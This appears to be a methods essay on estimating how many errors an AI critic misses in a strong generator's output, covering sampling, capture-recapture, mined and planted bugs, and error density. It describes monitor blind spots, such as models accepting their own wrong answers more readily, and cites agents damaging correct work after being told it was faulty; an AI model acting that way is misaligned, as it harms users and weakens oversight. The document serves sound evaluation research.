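Dividing by *q*ᵢ corrects for the uneven selection. With 1,000 draws from 9,425 outputs and equal chances, each error found counts as 9.4 errors, as before. An error in an output with ten times that chance counts as 0.94. Every output that could contain an error needs some chance of selection, or the estimate leaves it out. Marchant and Rubinstein make the selection adaptive by drawing and labeling outputs in small batches and using the labels from each batch to improve the selection chances for the next.

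Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two methods to estimate the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier. The true rate was 0.99%, close to the 1% in the running example. With 100 labels, the estimate's mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling, which would need roughly 900 labels to match it. An adaptive method did slightly better, reducing the mean squared error to about a tenth. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, report needing up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods to measure a score that combines precision and recall on rare kinds of image.

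I would not expect savings of that size for a critic's recall — and the results themselves suggest caution.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured a classifier's error rate using the classifier's own scores. This works if a model tends to be unsure where it is wrong. On a set of breast cancer records, the scores were a poor guide, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Measuring a critic's recall depends on finding the errors it missed, and its own confidence may be least informative about those.

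Suppose each output's chance of selection depends on the critic's confidence, and the critic was confident that all 20 outputs with missed errors were correct. Each of them might then have only a 1 in 100 chance of entering the sample. About 82% of the time, the sample would contain none of them, and recall would appear to be 100%. Most of the remaining samples would contain one, which would count as 100 missed errors, and recall would appear to be 44%. The estimated number of missed errors would average out at the correct 20 over many samples, but an evaluator draws only one. If that sample contains no missed errors, nothing in it shows that the recall estimate is wrong.

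Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, guard against overconfident scores by taking 90% of the model's probability and adding 5 percentage points, so an output with a score of zero gets a 5% probability of being positive. Poms and colleagues instead drew only from the items with the highest scores, widening the range as they went. This can undersample false negatives, which they accepted because the method made their estimates much less variable. It is a poor choice for measuring recall at a low base rate, because the false negatives are what the evaluator is looking for.

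Taking the scores from something other than the critic, such as a different model or the test results, is safer, and so is keeping part of the budget for purely random draws. If 500 of the 1,000 labels go to a random sample of the unflagged outputs, the chance that it contains none of the 20 missed errors is about one in three, which is worse than the 11% for a full random sample but far better than 82%.

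### Estimating what two critics both missed

Capture-recapture doesn't require reading the unflagged outputs. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was about half of the population.

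With critics, the two catches are the errors that each one finds in the same outputs. Suppose critic A finds 60 real errors, critic B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. A found 40 of B's 50 errors, so its recall appears to be 80%. If its 60 errors are 80% of the total, there are 75 errors in all. In general,

total errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Together the critics found 70 different errors, leaving about five that neither found. The Chapman formula, a common variant for small samples, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It also gives about 75 here.

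Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s or so to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a capture and applied the method to 13 review sessions. They could not check the estimates directly because nobody knew the true number of defects in those sessions.

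False reports raise the estimate. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem with "ghosts", nonexistent animals that laboratory errors add to the data and that are never caught again. If each critic's list included five false alarms that reviewers had confirmed, the counts would be 65, 55 and 40. The estimated total would rise from 75 to 89, and A's apparent recall would fall from 80% to 73%.

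Shared blind spots have the opposite effect, and they are the bigger worry with language models. The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find an error if A has found it. Suppose there are really 100 errors, and neither critic can recognise 25 of them. A could still find 60 and B 50, with 40 found by both. The formula would still give a total of 75 and put A's recall at 80%, when it is really 60%. The formula also overestimates recall, though less severely, whenever some errors are easier than others for both critics to find.

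There is good evidence of shared blind spots, at least when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its wrong answers were. Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher.

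A critic that catches 80% of other models' errors accepts the other 20%, so its odds of accepting an error are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 would give it a recall of about 63% on its own errors, and multiplying by 8.53 would give about 32%. The models in the study were small and judged images, so these figures may not carry over to a large model that reviews code. But the effect had the same direction in all six models.

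Even when a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. A second run of the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a second critic. Jin and colleagues did not measure how often two different critics miss the same errors, which may also happen with models from different developers.

Capture-recapture should use two critics that work as differently as possible, such as a language model and a set of automated tests, and people should check every error that either critic reports. Even then, the estimated total is best read as a lower bound, and the recall as an upper bound. A random sample of the outputs that neither critic flagged gives a partial check. If it contains more errors than the formula predicts, the critics tend to miss the same errors.

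### Using errors from a project's history

Software projects keep records of their past bugs, which can supply hundreds of natural errors without anyone reading thousands of correct outputs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used such records to build CRBugBench, a benchmark for code review. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at a large company. In each task, a critic reviews a code change that introduced a known bug, but is not told that the change contains one.

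Half of the open-source bugs come from review comments. A human reviewer pointed out the bug before the project merged the change, and the author then fixed it. People found the other half only after the merge, and these are harder to trace. For each one, Yang and colleagues started from the later change that fixed the bug and used the project's version history to find which earlier change had last touched each line the fix deleted or modified. They took the change responsible for the largest share of those lines as the one that introduced the bug.

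This method, known as SZZ, can attribute a bug to the wrong change, such as when someone tidied a line that already contained the bug. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model check whether the lines SZZ identified had introduced the bug, which cut 1,168 candidates to 736. A further screening left 689. They inspected 40 bugs from the finished collection by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available context.

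The critic ranks its findings by severity, and three judge models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. Recall at *k* is the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the critic's top *k* findings. It reflects how many comments a developer is willing to read. These are the results for the best critic, built on Claude Opus 5:

| Findings counted | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs found after merging |
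|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| Top 3 | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| Top 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Top 10 | 86.0% | 68.6% |

The choice of *k* affects comparisons between critics. On bugs caught before merging, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about 3 points if only the top finding counts, and by about 10 points if the top five count. Opus 4.8 averaged fewer than three findings per review, so it rarely had a fourth or fifth to count, while Opus 5 averaged about six. Recall at *k* does not penalize the extra findings that were wrong.

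All ten models in the comparison did worse on the bugs found after merging, by 15 to 23 points at *k* = 5. These bugs had already got past human review or had never received any comment. They better represent the errors of a generator that rarely makes mistakes, because its obvious errors are mostly gone. Pooling the two groups would give 71.9% for the best critic, but that figure depends on Yang and colleagues' choice to include equal numbers of each.

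Even the later bugs had to be found by somebody, so a collection of known errors contains too many that are easy to find. Suppose half of a generator's errors are easy and half are hard, and a critic catches 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Its true recall is 80%. If people have found 90% of the easy errors but only 30% of the hard ones, three quarters of the known errors are easy, and the critic's recall on them is 87.5%. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the human-detected bugs in the CriticGPT study.

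The tracing method adds its own bias. SZZ traces only lines that a fix deletes or modifies, so it can't trace a bug whose fix only inserts a missing check. Bugs of omission may therefore be scarce in the later group. Yang and colleagues also dropped bugs with vague reports, which could remove some of the more confusing ones.

A model may also have seen a public bug and its fix in training. The private codebases rule this out, and performance fell by up to 25.5% on them. The drop isn't necessarily due to memorisation, because the private bugs were also harder to spot. Only 22.8% of them were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs, and Yang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the performance gap to that difference.

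A new generator's bugs will take months to surface, and until then the evaluator has only the errors of earlier models and of people. CRBugBench includes changes going back to 2015, long before models wrote much code. A critic's recall on those bugs is useful, but the only direct evidence about the new generator's own errors comes from labelling its outputs, including those the critic didn't flag.

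## Making planted errors that match the new generator's mistakes

Natural errors from a strong generator are scarce, so evaluators plant errors and measure the critic's recall on those. Software testers have used an older version of this idea for decades. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills developed error seeding to estimate how many faults a program contains, and described it in an IBM technical report. The method is a form of capture-recapture in which a tester inserts known faults into a program, in place of making a first catch, and someone else debugs it. The share of known faults that the debugger finds serves as an estimate of the share of real faults found.

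Suppose an evaluator plants 20 errors in a batch of outputs, and the critic finds 16 of them along with 8 natural errors. Its recall on planted errors is 80%. If its recall on natural errors is also 80%, the batch contained 10 natural errors and the critic missed two. In general,

natural errors = natural errors found × (planted errors / planted errors found)

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, describes a program with 80 errors of its own and 20 seeded ones. If a debugger finds 25 errors and 5 of them are seeded, the estimate of the program's own errors is exactly 80. If 6 of the 25 are seeded, the estimate falls to 63, and if 4 are, it rises to 105.

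A bigger problem is that the formula assumes planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. The Air Force report starts from what it calls "the rash assumption that basically the process works", then lists reasons why some errors are hard to find, such as their position in the program or other errors that hide them. If the critic's recall on natural errors is 40%, the 8 it found came from 20, and it missed 12 instead of two. The counts of 16 and 8 can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the planted errors resemble the natural ones.

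### Ways to get errors out of a strong generator

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a model, and sort them by where the errors come from. In a natural benchmark, a model makes the errors while doing the intended task, and people identify them afterwards. In a semi-natural one, the model still makes the errors itself, but the builders choose or alter the conditions so that it makes more. In a synthetic one, the builders create the errors directly, as they do when they plant errors.

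| Route | Kind | Main cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People edit correct outputs | Synthetic | Expert time | Errors that people think of |
| A program edits by fixed rules | Synthetic | Studying real errors to write the rules | Right kinds of error in the wrong places |
| A model edits correct outputs | Synthetic | Filtering and checking | Awkward wording, invalid errors |
| Keep only edits that a critic missed | Synthetic | Many discarded edits | Too many of that critic's blind spots |
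| Give the generator harder tasks | Semi-natural | Labelling difficult work | Errors that ordinary tasks rarely cause |
| Withhold context from the generator | Semi-natural | Designing the gaps | Too many guesses and inventions |
| Sample the same task many times | Semi-natural | Computing and an automatic check | Errors from a few hard tasks |

Human editing was the main source of bugs for CriticGPT, but McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant subtle errors instead, in the hope that these would be closer to a model's usual mistakes. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had two models plant errors in 623 machine-learning papers, using prompts and no special training. Their procedure was as follows:

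1. A model reads a paper and lists its main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, and explains the error.
3. A fresh copy of the model rejects edits that are not real errors or that it considers too easy.
4. Another fresh copy searches the altered paper for errors. If it finds the planted one, the researchers discard that edit.

GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and 632 (7%) survived all four steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025, and 1,560 (39%) survived. Most of the difference came from the third step, where GPT-5 rejected about four fifths of its own errors as too easy and Gemini rejected about a sixth. In the final search, each model found roughly half of the remaining errors.

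People then checked 59 errors from each model and judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's to be valid. The invalid ones included edits that only restated an assumption or limitation the paper already had. Invalid errors lower measured recall, as wrong labels do. If 10% of planted errors are invalid, a perfect critic appears to have 90% recall.

Measured recall also depends on which model plants the errors. When three other models each named up to ten suspect passages per paper, they found 25% to 39% of the errors Gemini planted but only 16% to 28% of those GPT-5 planted. Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5 wrote harder errors or filtered out more of the easy ones.

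Selecting errors that a critic missed makes a test harder, but one miss doesn't show that the critic can't find the error. In a later test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had missed in its earlier search. The later test had more lenient scoring and used the finished paper instead of its source text, which may explain some of these detections. Detection also varies from run to run.

Models are not always good at planting errors. Some refused to write false science when Xi and colleagues asked them to. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models prompted to plant errors often announced the mistake or made an implausible one. The researchers instead studied the mistakes that models made in long multiplication, then wrote a program to plant errors. Half of the errors the program planted in addition steps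 were wrongly carried digits.

Semi-natural errors don't require artificial edits. Belikova and Rykov describe two benchmarks that use them: PsiloQA withholds the context a model needs to answer a question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries likely to cause failures. They warn that such sets overrepresent the failures that the chosen condition produces. Suppose an evaluator hides one file of a software project from the generator, and the generator then calls a function that doesn't exist. A critic that can read the whole project may spot this easily, though it would struggle with an error the generator made after reading the same files.

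Repeated sampling can collect errors without changing the task. If 1% of outputs contain errors, about 5,000 samples would yield 50, and if tests can identify the failures, no one has to read the other 4,950. McAleese and colleagues tried this by drawing many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-competition problems. They paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The contractors struggled with the harder problems, and a critic's comments did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because they had used far more compute to find the solutions than to criticise them. They expected the approach to become more attractive as models improve.

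The 50 errors may come from only a few tasks, though, because a strong generator tends to fail repeatedly on the same ones, so the evaluator should limit how many errors any one task contributes. Automatic checks also miss some errors. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, studied models that turn a written planning problem into equations and then into code that solves them. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the outputs that reached the correct optimal value still misrepresented the problem. An evaluator who collected only wrong final answers would miss all of these.

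### Whether recall on planted errors carries over

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted and real errors in scientific papers. They planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 AI papers and ranked each by how closely the altered statement was linked to one of the paper's main claims. The best system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions in the main claims. A contradiction counted as found if any of four reviews caught it. All systems generally did worse on contradictions further from the main claims.

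The real errors came from papers that their authors had withdrawn. A judge model compared each review with the author's withdrawal note. The best system's review raised a similar problem for 26% of these papers and matched the note exactly for 16%. The other three systems raised a similar problem for 5% to 18% of the papers. Every system did worse on the real errors than on the planted ones.

We can't attribute the whole drop to planting. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the developers had designed the systems for machine-learning conferences. The withdrawal notes were also sometimes vague. One mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the judge did not count a review that questioned the lemma's correctness as an exact match. But some planted errors may have been easy to spot from their wording. Human raters found that, of 50 they examined, 34%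 did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Teo and colleagues concluded that unnatural wording should, if anything, make their benchmark easier than real error detection.

Wu and colleagues controlled the errors much more closely. They trained three small models to notice and fix their own errors in four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Four fifths of the worked solutions in the training data were correct. The rest contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

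For multiplication, they also checked how well the planted errors covered the models' own. They took 100 solutions in which a model trained only on correct examples had made an error, and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each. The exact natural error appeared among the planted ones in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Even so, the trained models were much better at recognising planted errors than natural ones:

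| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error did not always lead to a correction either. Qwen corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and it sometimes identified a mistake and then repeated it. The training improved multiplication accuracy by less than five points. It improved Sudoku accuracy by about ten points for two of the models and made no difference for the third.

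Matching the kinds of error was therefore not enough. A program plants errors at random points, whereas a model makes its own errors where it assigns the wrong step a high probability. The experiment tested small models checking themselves, so a separate critic may not show the same drop. But a critic that shares the generator's blind spots could have the same difficulty, and randomly planted errors would not reveal it.

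OptArgus gives a more encouraging result, because the same critic did better on both planted errors and natural outputs. Li and colleagues built three test sets from the same 484 planning problems: correct solutions, 1,266 solutions with one planted error each, and 6,292 expert-labelled outputs from 13 models. They compared a critic made of several specialised agents with one that did everything in a single prompt. On planted errors, the team of agents named the right broad category in its first diagnosis 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the single prompt. On natural outputs, the team scored 0.617 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.521 for the single prompt.

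The same critic scored better on both sets, but the scores use different measures, so they don't show whether planted errors were easier to catch. This is weak evidence because it is only one comparison, but it suggests that a planted set can help an evaluator choose between critics even if it is a poor guide to how many errors they will miss.

The natural bugs in CriticGPT's test sets were ones a rater had already caught, while contractors had tried to choose inserted bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. This selection favored easy natural bugs and hard inserted ones, so the finding that people had more trouble spotting the inserted bugs doesn't necessarily contradict the studies in which natural errors were harder.

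In the peer-review study, by contrast, the natural errors were the ones that had already been missed. The withdrawn papers' authors had not noticed them at least until the papers were public, while Teo and colleagues chose planted contradictions by their place in the argument, without requiring that a critic had missed them. Wu and colleagues used natural errors that a model had just made while trying to be correct. So whether natural errors look harder or easier than planted ones depends largely on how researchers found the natural ones.

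The errors a strong generator still makes are probably more like those in the withdrawn papers than like bugs a rater spotted at first reading. So I expect recall on ordinary planted errors to overestimate the critic's recall on the generator's real errors, while recall on errors selected because the critic missed them could underestimate it. There is no standard correction factor, and in the table above, recall on natural errors ranges from less than a tenth to more than three quarters of recall on planted errors.

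### Matching the mix of errors

Part of the gap comes from the mix of error types, and an evaluator can correct for that. Critics find some types much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant*, edited models' explanations of moral judgements about images in three ways. They removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Six models then looked for the errors:

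| Type of planted error | Found by models | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | 30% to 68% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 70% to 94% | 69% |
| Invented detail | 50% to 88% | 66% |

Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in unedited explanations from the same models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations they profiled. Omissions were also the errors the models were worst at finding.

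In a repeated test, a model acting as critic identified the error in 100% of attempts for contradictions, 95.6% for invented details and 28.4% for omissions. On a planted set with equal numbers of each type, its recall would be 75%. If 60% of a generator's errors were omissions and the other two types made up 20% each, its recall on those errors would be 56%.

An evaluator can adjust for the mix in a new generation as follows:

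1. Collect the new generator's known natural errors, preferably from a random sample that people labelled without the critic's help.
2. Sort them by what a reader would have to do to notice them, such as redo a calculation, compare two distant passages or realise that something is missing. Record where in the output they occur.
3. Plant errors of each type in similar places, roughly in proportion to the natural mix. If a rare type would get too few to measure, plant more of it.
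4. Measure recall separately for each type.
5. Multiply each type's recall by its share of the natural errors, and add the results.

recall = sum over types of (share of natural errors × recall on that type)

If the mix of planted errors exactly matches the natural mix, weighting gives the same answer as counting all the planted errors together. Weighting is needed when the proportions differ, or when a new generator changes the natural mix.

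Suppose a critic catches 90% of surface errors, which are visible in a single line, and 40% of deep errors, which require following the whole argument. If the old generator's errors are 70% surface and 30% deep, the critic's recall is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. If the new generator's errors are 20% surface and 80% deep, recall falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, even though the critic is just as good at catching each type.

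This could also explain why recall was 80% on planted errors and 40% on natural ones in the case at the start of the section. The critic would get these scores if 16 of the 20 planted errors were surface errors and all the natural errors were deep.

Seeding estimates can use the same correction. Suppose the 8 natural errors the critic found include 6 surface errors and 2 deep ones. Dividing each count by the recall for its type gives about 6.7 surface errors and 5 deep ones, a total of roughly 12, compared with 10 from the pooled formula. The 1977 Air Force report extended error seeding to categories of difficulty, including a version that assumes the tester knows the program's mix of categories and can seed errors in proportion to it.

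The first step matters because the errors the critic reports overrepresent the types it catches best. If 100 errors are split evenly between surface and deep, this critic will report 45 of the 50 surface errors and 20 of the 50 deep ones, so surface errors will appear to make up 69% of the total. Dividing each count by the recall for that type recovers the even split, provided the recall figures hold for natural errors.

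Keeping only planted errors that the critic missed changes the mix in the opposite direction. On average, the critic misses 7 of 70 surface errors and 18 of 30 deep errors, so deep errors rise from 30% to 72% of the set. If each run is independent, recall on these 25 errors is 54%, compared with 75% on the full set. Weighting by type corrects this only if all errors of one type are equally hard. The filter probably also keeps the harder errors within each type, which would make recall on each type look too low too.

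Recall on an error type also depends on what the evaluator tells the critic. With a general prompt, the model in the study by Park and colleagues found 31% of omissions. Given a list of the error types, it found 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised recall to 90% but also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. The evaluator should use the prompt that the critic will have in ordinary work, without hints about the planted errors.

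### How uncertain the mix is

The natural mix is hard to estimate from the ten or so errors that 1,000 labelled outputs contain at a 1% base rate. If 8 of the 10 are deep, the 95% interval for the share of deep errors runs from 44% to 97%. With recall fixed at 90% on surface errors and 40% on deep ones, the weighted recall could be anywhere from 41% to 68%:

| Known natural errors | Deep errors among them | 95% interval for the deep share | Weighted recall |
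|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% | 41% to 68% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | 45% to 57% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 46% to 55% |

These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the mix. The recall figures for each type are also uncertain, by an amount that depends partly on the number of planted errors.

Ten errors may be too few even to show that the mix has changed. If an evaluator also had ten errors from the old generator and 3 of them were deep, the weighted recall for that generator would be between 57% and 87%, which overlaps with the new generator's range. The best estimates are 75% for the old generator and 50% for the new one, but the data would also fit a much smaller drop.

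A small sample can also miss a type of error. If a type accounts for 10% of natural errors, there is a 35% chance that the ten known errors include none of that type. The evaluator should therefore plant some errors of plausible types that haven't appeared yet, and report recall for several possible mixes of types. In the two-type example, recall is at least 40% for any mix, as long as the planted errors of each type are as hard as the natural ones.

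Even a few natural errors can test that last condition. Suppose the critic catches 90% of planted deep errors but only 3 of 8 natural ones. If its true recall on natural errors were also 90%, it would catch 3 or fewer less than once in a thousand tries, so the planted errors are clearly too easy. If it had caught 70% of the planted errors and had the same true recall on natural ones, it would catch 3 or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evaluator would need more natural errors to be sure.

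### Signs that a planted set is out of date

A planted set can go out of date without any change to its contents, because the generator and the critic both change around it. Several signs suggest that it needs replacing:

- New natural errors don't fit any of the planted types, or occur in very different proportions.
- The critic finds nearly all the planted errors, but reviewers keep finding natural errors that it missed.
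- Recall is clearly higher on planted errors than on natural errors of the same type.
- The generator now works with different tools or on longer tasks, and the planted errors still come from the old kind of work.
- A newer critic may have seen the original outputs or the planted set in training.

Xi and colleagues chose papers that appeared online after January 2025 so that the models were less likely to have seen them, and they warn that their fixed set may become outdated as new models arrive. Their procedure can produce a fresh set from newer papers, but this is expensive with a strong model because only 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote passed every filter and ended up in a paper that could be compiled. Producing more errors the same way also would not fix an outdated mix of errors, so the evaluator should first collect and sort some of the new generator's own errors.

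## Choosing how many planted errors to include

An evaluator who plants errors in a test has to decide what share of the items will contain errors and how many errors to put in each of those items. Anyone who also trains the critic has to decide what share of the training data will be faulty. People may call any of these three numbers the error density, but they have different effects, and knowing the best value for one is little help in choosing the others.

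### The share of faulty test items

The margin of error on recall depends on the number of faulty items in the test, and the margin on the false-alarm rate depends on the number of correct ones. The ratio between the two groups affects scores that combine them, such as precision. On a set of 500 faulty and 500 correct items, the critic in the running example would report 400 faulty items and 25 correct ones, for a precision of 94%. At a 1% base rate, its precision would drop to 14% and its F1 score would drop from 0.86 to 0.24.

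Making only 1% of the test items faulty wastes labels, although it would give a realistic precision score. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 test items. The last column shows the approximate 95% interval for precision at a 1% base rate, calculated from the two measured rates with the precision formula.

| Faulty items | Correct items | Margin on recall | Margin on false-alarm rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
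|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | ±25 points | ±1.4 points | 10% to 20% |
| 100 | 900 | ±8 points | ±1.4 points | 11% to 18% |
| 500 | 500 | ±3.5 points | ±1.9 points | 10% to 19% |

The realistic mix gives almost no information about recall, and it estimates precision no better than the even split does. The middle option estimates precision best because precision at a low base rate depends mostly on false alarms, and measuring a small false-alarm rate well requires many correct items. An evaluator who kept the realistic mix would need 9,900 correct items to include 100 faulty ones.

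It is better to choose the numbers of faulty and correct items separately. As calculated earlier, a 10-point margin on a recall near 80% takes about 62 faulty items. A 2-point margin on a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 460 correct ones, and a 1-point margin takes about 1,800. The evaluator can then calculate precision for any base rate without changing the test.

Published benchmarks vary a lot in density. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had models judge short programs, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in copies of scientific papers. The last column shows the precision that the critic in the running example would score on each mix:

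| Benchmark | Faulty items | Correct items | Share faulty | Example critic's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench (Yang and colleagues) | 1,800 code changes | None | 100% | 100% |
| Short programs (Farrag) | 612 | 424 | 59% | 96% |
| Peer-review audit (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 45 copies per field, with up to four errors each | 15 copies per field | 75% | 98% |
| Fifteen models checking each other (Zhou and colleagues) | 4 of 8 answers per problem, where possible | 4 of 8 | About 50% | 94% |

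None of these sets resembles the output of a generator with a 1% error rate. This doesn't distort the recall figures, but a precision score from any of the sets would badly mislead a developer. CRBugBench has no correct code changes, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. It would be 87.5% for the example critic at any density, so it can't show how many of the critic's reports would be wrong in use. Farrag shows this by converting the measured rates into expected results for 100 programs, of which 10 are buggy.

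### Several errors in one item

Planting several errors in each item saves money, because the critic is tested on more errors each time it reads an item. But the errors can affect each other. Two sign errors in a derivation may cancel out and leave a correct answer. If an evaluator alters both a figure in a table and the total in the text, the mismatch may reveal both errors. A critic limited to five comments may use them on the obvious errors and leave out a subtle one.

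Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of four types at three levels of severity, which made twelve errors for most papers, and spread them over three copies of each paper so that no copy had more than four. They then checked whether an obvious error drew attention away from the others in its copy. The AI reviewers found 47% of errors when the most severe other error in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The 95% interval for the change from clear to blatant runs from a drop of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2, so a moderate effect is still possible.

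Every faulty copy had several errors, so this comparison can't show whether an error is easier or harder to find when it is the only one. Testing that would take twelve copies of each paper instead of three, which Zubeldia and colleagues did not have the resources for. They found that whether a reviewer detected one error in a paper barely predicted whether they would detect another, so twelve errors in one paper gave almost as much information about recall as twelve errors in different papers would have. That might not hold for twelve errors of the same type.

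Scoring by item instead of by error can inflate recall. If a critic finds each planted error half the time, independently of the others, it will find at least one in 94% of items that contain four, but only 50% of items that contain one.

When a strong generator's output is faulty, it usually contains only one error. If errors occur independently, about 17% of the first generator's faulty outputs contain more than one error, compared with about 0.5% of the third generator's. One planted error per item is therefore the better default for a strong generator. To reduce checking, the evaluator can put different errors into separate copies of the same output, as long as the critic reads each copy in a fresh context. If an item contains several errors, the evaluator should score each one separately, as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT.

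### How a critic can learn the density

A critic that reads each item in a fresh context has no information about the other items except what the prompt provides. Unless the prompt indicates how common faulty items are, the critic will treat a given item the same way whether 1% or 90% of the test set is faulty.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) told each model that the function it was reading contained a bug, which amounts to telling it that the error density is 100%. The prompt was meant to test whether models could identify and explain bugs, and to rule out trivial answers that always predict no error. But the results may overstate how often a model would notice a bug without the hint, and they can't show how often it would report a bug in correct code.

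A prompt can also imply an error without mentioning one. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models that had to explain and fix code tended to assume it was defective and made unnecessary changes to correct programs. The researchers wrote two alternative prompts that didn't require a fix, one of which asked the model to list the requirements and then check the code against each.

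Farrag tested the same kind of prompt on newer models. Asking for an explanation and a fix, rather than only a verdict, raised the share of correct programs they rejected by 5.4 percentage points, or by 2.2 points after further corrections to the labels. Farrag also cites a study by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after someone told them it was faulty.

Even naming the kinds of error to look for can increase both detection and false reports. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a short prompt that listed four kinds of error. On astrophysics papers, the list raised detection by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model, but the share of the models' reports on clean papers that were clearly false rose from 1–9% to 17–27%. A much longer prompt, which also explained how to check for each kind of error, lowered that share to 3–6%.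 On machine-learning papers, the long prompt had no such advantage over the short one.

A critic that reads fifty files in one session, or keeps notes from earlier reviews, can also infer from its own findings how common errors are. To test this, an evaluator can put the same items into a mostly correct batch and one where half the items contain errors, then compare the critic's reports on those items. If the reports differ, the test has to use batches with a realistic error rate, even though that takes many more correct items.

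### Planted errors for human reviewers

People do see the stream, and they tend to miss rare things. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people mostly remain just as able to tell targets from other things, but want more evidence before they report one. However, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that rare targets led to more misses but no fewer false alarms when people searched continuously.

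People who label outputs or check a critic's reports will probably catch a larger share of the errors in a practice set where half the outputs are faulty than in the real work of a strong generator.

When people find out after each decision whether they were right, they learn that targets are rare and become stricter about what counts as one. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people got no feedback and instead widened their idea of what counted as a target. Reviewers who rarely see a serious error and get no feedback might start reporting nitpicks as errors.

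Airport security faces the same problem, because real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags. Many airports therefore use Threat Image Projection (TIP), which adds prerecorded X-ray images of threats to between 1% and 4% of the bags that screeners examine. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the system planted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Airports use TIP to measure how many threats each screener catches and to keep screeners expecting them. EU rules require extra training for any screener whose hit rate falls below a set level.

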